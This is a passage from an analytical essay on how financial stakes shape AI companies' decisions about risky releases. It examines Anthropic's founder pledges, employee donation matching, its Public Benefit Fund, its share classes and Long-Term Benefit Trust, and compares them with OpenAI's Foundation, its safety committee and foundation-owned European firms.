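| 50 cents | 144 million |
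| $1 | 240 million |
| $2 | 432 million |

A donor in the last row has more reason to want a high share price than a selfish person who kept the whole stake.

A donor who cares about other people should also count the harm the company might do to them. With the odds from the earlier example and Anthropic's value at listing, the release would bring the charity an expected $717 million and cause outsiders an expected $250 billion of harm. The donations would offset that harm only if each dollar did about $350 worth of good. But Anthropic says that it, its founders and its staff have together committed roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. If the donor counted all those gifts, each dollar would need to do only about $19 worth of good. An employee who is optimistic about charity, or who underestimates the risk, could sincerely conclude that a dangerous release was justified.

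The conflict shrinks most when the charity sells the shares and buys other investments, because a fall in Anthropic's share price then no longer affects the gift. But selling quickly would be hard, because a rapid sale could push the price down. The cofounders' pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 980 million that Anthropic priced in its stock market listing.

### The cofounders' pledge

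Dario Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026, in an essay about the risks of AI. He argued that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", as Fore reports. At the time, Forbes estimated that each cofounder was worth about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Each cofounder plans to keep a fifth of their shares, and that fifth is now worth more than $3.7 billion.

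The pledge isn't legally binding. Anthropic's listing documents call the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Days after the listing, the amounts, timing and recipients of the gifts were still undecided. The cofounders may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares, though they could sell some after about six months.

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the cofounders could give directly to charities, or use private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up the money and normally takes the tax deduction immediately, but can recommend grants years later. The choice affects how soon the money is put to use. It doesn't have to affect who runs Anthropic, because the cofounders can keep their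 joint voting power after giving away nearly all their shares.

Cofounders have reasons to wait before giving their shares away. They may learn more about which causes are worth funding, and few people could quickly choose good recipients for $16 billion. Breaking a public promise would also be embarrassing, but until a cofounder transfers the shares, they could still change their mind and keep the whole stake. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

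Some gifts may come sooner. Pollard reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one cofounder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. Some charities also owned Anthropic shares before the listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two of these charities. Those shares could have come from founders, employees or outside investors.

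Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The transfer removes their personal financial interest much more reliably than a revocable pledge would, though they may still want the stake to gain value to support the nonprofit's work.

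### Matched donations by employees

Anthropic adds its own shares when employees give theirs to charity. In 2022, it advertised jobs with a match of three shares for every share donated, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. For people who joined from 2025, the company reportedly cut the match to one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant. Employees who had pledged under the old terms appear to have kept them. Canelakes confirms both match rates from the plan documents, with longer-serving staff still getting the higher one.

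About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching program. The company had set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). From this figure, and at a price of around $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company would add $53 billion. That is about $2.30 from the company for every dollar from staff, so most of the pledged shares must qualify for the more generous match.

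The match greatly increases what charities receive, but it also gives a generous employee more reason to want a high share price. Suppose an early employee owns a million shares and pledges half of them. The company adds 1.5 million, so the charity gets 2 million shares and the employee keeps 500,000. If the price rises by $1, the employee gains $500,000 and the charity gains $2 million. An employee who values the charity's gain as much as their own therefore has an interest in 2.5 million shares, two and a half times as many as before the pledge. Under the newer terms, an employee who pledged 250,000 of their million shares would have an interest in 1.25 million.

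Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders pay for the match. The 550 million shares are about 3% of the company, so the match dilutes everyone else by roughly that much. Employees who donate nothing are also diluted, without the benefit of having a gift matched.

Most employees can't yet sell or donate the bulk of their shares. Canelakes reports that their lock-up lasts up to 180 days, so large gifts are unlikely before spring 2027. Many of those gifts may go to donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on.

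OpenAI's staff have less freedom to donate, because the company requires written consent for any transfer of its equity. An employee who doesn't get consent can sell shares in a tender offer and donate the cash, but normally has to pay tax on the gain. If an employee sold $1 million of shares and owed 30% in tax, $700,000 would be left for the charity, before counting any deduction for the gift. Donating the shares directly would usually avoid this tax. The consent rule also lets OpenAI block a gift to an organization that criticizes it. If OpenAI went public, this power would matter much less once any lock-up ended, because shareholders could then transfer ordinary listed shares freely.

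### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own charitable fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its listing. It gave the fund 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company as of June 30, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that before the announcement, executives at both companies had been describing plans to share their wealth as a response to the disruption AI could cause to jobs.

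Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It gives job loss as an example of a problem that may need bolder action than the $200 million the company had already committed to it. The fund can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, but the company itself can still spend on policy. Canelakes reports that it gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

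The fund's purposes are so broad that it's hard to tell what would count as failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. A month later, the company had announced no timetable for payments either, though it promised more details on governance in the coming months.

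These gaps matter more because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. At OpenAI, by contrast, the nonprofit controls the business. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $3.5 billion for a fund of this size, and largely forbids them to do business with their insiders. Those rules don't apply to an ordinary company.

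Anthropic chose this form because it makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving. That is sensible if nobody knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment or what would help. But the company could still name independent overseers and set a minimum yearly payment while leaving the recipients open.

Anthropic's board may also add 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, reportedly the listing price. The first addition would therefore come at about $124.50 a share. It would give the fund about 1.2 billion shares worth roughly $150 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price would more than double the fund's value. The fund doesn't have to give back any shares if the price falls. For anyone who cares mainly about the fund's work, this is a convex payoff, like that of a new stock option.

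The fund holds Class N stock, which normally carries no votes. Anthropic says these shares generally gain votes when an unaffiliated buyer or recipient acquires them.

### Charities that depend on one company's shares

Charities have started preparing for this money. In July 2026, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), founded by Moskovitz and Tuna, increased its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investments to supply many more recipients with the phones they need to receive payments.

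These plans are worth less when the share price falls. On the day of the listing, TechCrunch estimated that the fund, staff pledges and matches totaled $156 billion. Canelakes repeated the calculation four days later and got $144 billion, because the share price had fallen.

Pollard quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The movement lost a major donor when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in fraud. Shorb expects midsize donors to play a large part this time. Having hundreds of separate donors protects a charity if one of them changes their mind or is disgraced, but if they all hold Anthropic shares, they could all have to cut their giving at once.

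For a charity that distributes malaria nets, this is mostly a budgeting problem. An AI safety group may also have a conflict of interest, because its work can include criticizing Anthropic. Suppose a group has an annual budget of $20 million, $12 million of it from donated Anthropic shares. If it published a report that lowered the share price by 5%, it would lose about $600,000 in donations. If the report offended its donors, the group could lose the whole $12 million, so the need to keep their goodwill is a much bigger source of pressure than the share price.

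Nobody has measured whether such funding makes safety groups less critical. The experiment in which auditors were more lenient toward a company that had supposedly hired them gives some reason for concern. But many Anthropic employees are themselves worried about AI, and some may want to fund people who will challenge their employer. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, has also said he doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

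Safety groups can protect themselves by selling donated shares immediately and publishing the names of their large donors. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models could refuse all money from Anthropic's employees. Refusing will be harder if other donors stop funding safety work because they assume those employees will fund it.

### Pooling equity among safety startups

Some advocates of for-profit AI safety work have suggested that founders agree to share gains before anyone becomes rich. Each safety startup would put a little of its equity into a common trust, and every founder would own part of the trust. A founder whose company failed would still profit if another member succeeded. That could encourage people to try research that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked.

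The effect on rivalry depends on how much of their equity the founders pool. Suppose 20 founders each own 20% of their own startup and share the pool equally. One startup becomes worth $10 billion and the others fail.

| Part of each founder's stake in the pool | Founder's gain from $1 added to their own startup | Founder's gain from $1 added to another member | Payout to each founder whose startup failed |
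|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cents | nothing | nothing |
| A tenth | 18.1 cents | 0.1 cents | $10 million |
| Half | 10.5 cents | 0.5 cents | $50 million |
| All | 1 cent | 1 cent | $100 million |

A small pool insures founders generously but barely reduces their reason to compete. If they pool everything, they no longer gain by taking a customer from another member, and they can share research without losing money. But each founder then keeps only a twentieth of the financial reward for their own work, which brings back the free-rider problem.

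Pooling also leaves all the founders with an interest in the AI industry's growth. Many safety startups hope to sell their services, or the whole company, to large AI developers. A long pause in AI development could reduce the value of every startup in the pool, so the pool gives no founder a financial reason to support one. Pooling also weakens a benefit of competition, because a founder who would normally profit from exposing a flaw in a rival's safety product would now lose money by doing so.

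## Giving control to people who hold no shares

Caps, cash pay and pledges all change what founders and employees gain when the share price rises. A company can instead let them keep their shares and give the final decision to people who are financially disinterested, meaning they hold no shares or other stake whose value depends on the company's profits. An engineer with $50 million in stock could still argue for a release, but somebody with no financial stake in it would decide.

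Giving control to directors who hold no shares is similar to how courts work. An American federal judge can't hear a case involving a company in which they own shares, and nobody expects the parties to be neutral. But a judge can call on the state to enforce a ruling, while directors need the company's staff and investors to go along with their decisions.

### OpenAI's directors and its foundation

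OpenAI has used the idea since 2019, when it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes. It later said that its independent directors held no equity. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, only Ilya Sutskever had a stake, but the board still agreed to reinstate Altman within five days under pressure from staff and investors.

The current rules date from the restructuring of October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general also obtained safety conditions. On safety and security questions, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own standards for release. The committee's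 chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the business's board.

These powers are easier to use than the old board's. Directors who want to stop a single release no longer have to dismiss the chief executive, and staff are less likely to threaten mass resignation over a month's delay than over the loss of their leader.

The OpenAI Foundation has close ties to the business it oversees. When the restructuring took effect, the two had almost the same board members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Altman sat on both boards. Bret Taylor, who chaired both, also runs Sierra, a startup that builds customer service agents partly with OpenAI's models, and a rule about shares doesn't cover business ties of that kind.

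The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a financial interest too. In the earlier example of a risky release, a foundation with that stake in a $1 trillion company could expect to gain $11.7 billion for its charitable work. Its directors can't spend the money on themselves, but they may want it for the same reasons generous employees want their pledged shares to rise.

A stock market listing could make the rules even less clear. Stock exchanges generally treat directors who have no job or major business relationship with the company as independent, even if they own its shares. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in stock. A board could therefore have a majority of independent directors who all own shares.

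Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic divides control between people with very large stakes and people with none. Its S-1 filing describes five classes of common stock, three of which give their holders only votes and no claim on profits.

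| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
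| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic (2026) announced that the listing covered 1.127 billion Class A shares, for which buyers paid about $94 billion. These buyers can't win any general vote that the founders oppose. Investors have become used to such arrangements. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

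According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Ordinary shares would have given them substantial voting power, but they held Class N stock. This stock generally converts to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, so Amazon could sell someone else votes that it can't use itself.

Anthropic created Class T shares in 2023 for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who own no shares in the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it wanted directors to have the right incentives for balancing profit and public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

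The trust had four trustees when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Trustees appoint new members by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, but trustees can renew them without limit.

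**Class F.** Anthropic justifies giving the founders a majority of general votes by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). New share issues can't dilute this majority. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so ordinary investors would decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

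Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over this vote. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the listing price. If all seven founders gave away that much, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and still have a majority of general votes.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that people who control a company with a small stake become more dangerous to other shareholders as that stake shrinks, because they bear less of the cost of their own bad decisions. A smaller stake might still help Anthropic's mission. A founder with $400 million in shares could expect to gain about $18 million from the risky release, down from $900 million today. But founders who care less about money may still want to beat a competitor or be first to build something, and their votes would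 let them pursue those aims too.

Employees receive Class E stock in addition to their ordinary equity. According to Rijo, they lose the Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says it carries votes on "specified protections", so employees have no part in ordinary shareholder decisions.

### Who can stop whom at Anthropic

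Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees normally can't forbid the release, because they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the board, try to persuade the directors they elected, and replace those directors if they refuse to act. The trust has a more direct veto over risk reports that need its approval.

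Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That description is accurate as long as the trust's four directors are in place and willing to outvote the other three, whom the founders can choose with their majority of general votes.

For much of 2026, the trust's four directors were not all in place. The trust gained the right to elect a majority in February, according to Zinner. Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April, but Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

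Amodei would have lost this deciding vote on any matter where he had a conflict of interest. But under corporate law, a director usually has a conflict only if he stands to gain something other shareholders don't, such as a contract for another company he owns. Owning $20 billion of stock that would rise along with everyone else's normally wouldn't count. The trust could have avoided the problem by filling the seat quickly.

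Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust might again have only three directors on a board of seven.

Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The trust's directors could therefore block a sale of the company by refusing to put it to a vote, and the founders could vote down any sale the board approved. Public shareholders could not force or prevent a sale.

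The trust's directors could also dismiss Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The founders would keep their three seats but couldn't use their majority of general votes to remove the other four directors. They would have to persuade the trust or bypass it.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If that is right, people with enormous stakes in Anthropic can override the trustees it chose for having no financial stake.

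This would give Anthropic's employees a legal procedure for supporting the founders. They could vote while keeping their jobs and their shares, instead of threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

Requiring a very large majority might offer little protection in a crisis, since 94% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter in support of Altman. The method of counting would matter too. Weighting votes by equity would give early holders the most influence, while giving each employee one vote would give more to recent recruits, whose smaller fortunes might make them less protective of the share price.

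The need for employees' support also restrains the founders. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust to speed up a release would have to convince a workforce in which many people worry about AI. Class E would then give safety-minded staff a formal power that they lack at most companies.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for allowing some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors and can serve indefinitely. If they became careless or began using their power for a cause unrelated to the mission, ordinary elections couldn't remove them. At OpenAI, the check comes from attorneys general, who oversee its nonprofit. They have no personal stake in the company's share price, so they are more neutral than founders and staff.

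Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave and their special share disappears. The trustees could then have more power in 20 years than they do today, when the founders are still in charge and the company may be making its most consequential decisions.

### Whether investors can still end the trust

Before the listing, critics worried mainly about investors. In 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It described this power as a failsafe for a novel arrangement.

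An earlier version of the company's charter set the threshold at 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under that rule, any group with more than 15% of those votes could protect the trust. Another route required separate approval from different groups of shareholders, including holders of half the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. Preferred stock is the kind that startup investors usually buy.

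AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Directors may avoid upsetting investors if they know those investors can abolish the trust that appointed them.

Fried discussed the same power in 2026. Fortune reported on a paper that compared OpenAI and Anthropic and considered Anthropic's structure the better model. The key difference was that a supermajority of investors could terminate Anthropic's trust. Investors would prefer a trust they could terminate, but this power is a weakness for the mission because they are most likely to use it when the trust is costing them money.

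By October 2026, Loops had found no provision in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's special share to ordinary stock required its consent. Loops presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in the separate trust agreement, which was not yet public. Anthropic later filed the agreement with its S-1.

Under the new voting structure, outside investors probably can no longer end the trust alone. Class A shareholders have at most 49.9% of general votes, and Amazon and Google have none. Without the founders' support, even a unanimous vote of outside investors would fall well short of the old 85% requirement. The listing therefore resolves much of the concern about investors but creates one about founders and employees.

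### What disinterested directors may lack

Weiss doubts that disinterested outsiders will make better decisions, even when nobody can remove them. He distinguishes a conflict problem, in which managers see a danger but put profit first, from a competence problem, in which they fail to see it. Replacing insiders with outsiders reduces the first problem but can make the second worse.

Suppose 20 companies like the one in the earlier example each plan a release. Some releases have a 0.5% chance of disaster and are worth $69.5 billion to the world on average. The others have a 5% chance of disaster and cost the world $205 billion on average. An insider who owns shares can tell the two kinds apart but approves all of them, because even the riskier ones are profitable for shareholders. An outsider wants to approve only the safer ones, but misjudges 30% of each kind.

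| Riskier releases out of 20 | Result for the world if insiders decide | Result for the world if outsiders decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,116 billion | $863 billion |
| 4 | $292 billion | $532 billion |
| 10 | −$1,355 billion | −$129 billion |

If fewer than about one release in eight is of the riskier kind, the self-interested insiders do more good than the well-meaning outsiders. If better information meant that the outsiders misjudged only 10% of releases, the insiders would do more good only if fewer than about one in 28 were of the riskier kind.

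Outside directors depend heavily on managers for information, as OpenAI's old board complained. A company could reduce this dependence by giving trustees their own technical staff and letting risk evaluators report directly to them.

Expertise in AI safety is harder to find. Anthropic says its trustees have backgrounds that include AI safety, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in the prospectus is known mainly as an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was known mainly for that research, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. The people who know most about the risks often work at AI companies and own shares in them, so a strict rule on shareholdings excludes many of the best candidates.

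Self-serving bias may make insiders less competent than the example assumes, though. An insider who underestimates every risk has a competence problem too, and more technical knowledge may not correct it.

Weiss's other main objection, which resembles the superstakeholder argument, is that the company's suppliers, investors and staff have leverage over its directors. Even perfectly public-spirited directors might give in to any of these groups if the company would otherwise fail.

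Anthropic's contracts give its suppliers some of this leverage. Rijo reports that Google can make as much as $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A director's vote to delay a major model might therefore cost the company some financing as well as sales. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing power, fall due in the year after September 2026.

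Anthropic can afford to resist for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale, and only $10 billion of Google's funding remained available afterward. The sales also weaken another of Weiss's concerns, that unusual structures scare away investors. Buyers spent nearly $120 billion on new and existing shares, though most of them got no effective control. Few other startups could expect such generous terms, which supports his view that this remedy suits only an elite group.

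Trustees who hold no shares could also choose directors who hold many, and those directors vote on the company's plans. For the remedy to work as intended, the trust would have to choose directors without significant holdings, or the company would have to pay them in cash.

### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Foundations are the controlling owners of many large companies in northern Europe, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A foundation's directors typically can't keep its profits for themselves. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, since nobody in control gets rich by running them well.

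Earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as other companies on average. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen tried to explain this by studying 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this separation leads a foundation's directors to behave more like owners and less like managers defending their own decisions.

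The study can't prove that distance between the boards caused the better performance, because well-run companies may also be more willing to accept separate supervision. Still, it gives some reason to prefer separate boards. Anthropic's trustees are a different group from its directors, whereas OpenAI's Foundation and business began with nearly identical boards.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark also survived longer, borrowed less and changed their managers less often. These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants an AI company to be patient. However, both studies measured how the businesses fared, not whether foundations gave up profits to protect the public.

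A foundation may even push for faster growth. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the shares. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground in the weight-loss drug market, its chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave because they disagreed with the foundation about how many directors to replace. The foundation used its power to demand better commercial results. Its income depends on the company's success, as the OpenAI Foundation's does. Anthropic's trust has no such income, because its share carries no claim on profits.

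These older companies can also usually pay for their own growth, so their foundations rarely need to please new investors. AI companies that must raise tens of billions of dollars are in a weaker position.

Fried's comparison with Ben & Jerry's involves a more direct conflict between a mission and an owner. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The board had formal authority over the mission but couldn't enforce its decision against an owner that controlled the business.

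### Whether either body has blocked a profitable decision

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a profitable release. OpenAI's old board put investors' returns at risk when it dismissed Altman, but it couldn't enforce the dismissal.

Anthropic has made choices that probably cost it money, such as refusing the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Its managers publicly defended these choices, and nothing published suggests that the trustees forced them to act. The same managers own some of the largest stakes in the company, so these cases are better evidence about the founders' priorities than about the trust's power.

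The lack of a public veto could mean that the safeguards are working. Managers may drop a plan when they expect the directors to reject it, or a committee may obtain an extra month of testing in a private meeting. But the directors could equally be approving whatever they receive. Anthropic's trust has had little time to establish a record, because the directors it chose held a majority of board seats for only a few weeks before October 2026. OpenAI's committee has had more time, because the company gave it the power in September 2024 to delay releases.

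*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the listing will put more pressure on Anthropic's structure. A delayed release that once upset a few investors in private could now visibly lower the price of shares that thousands of employees are waiting to sell. Both companies could let outsiders judge how their guardians respond to this pressure by publishing each year how many releases these bodies questioned, how many they delayed and how often managers persuaded them to change their minds. They could do this without revealing how any model works.
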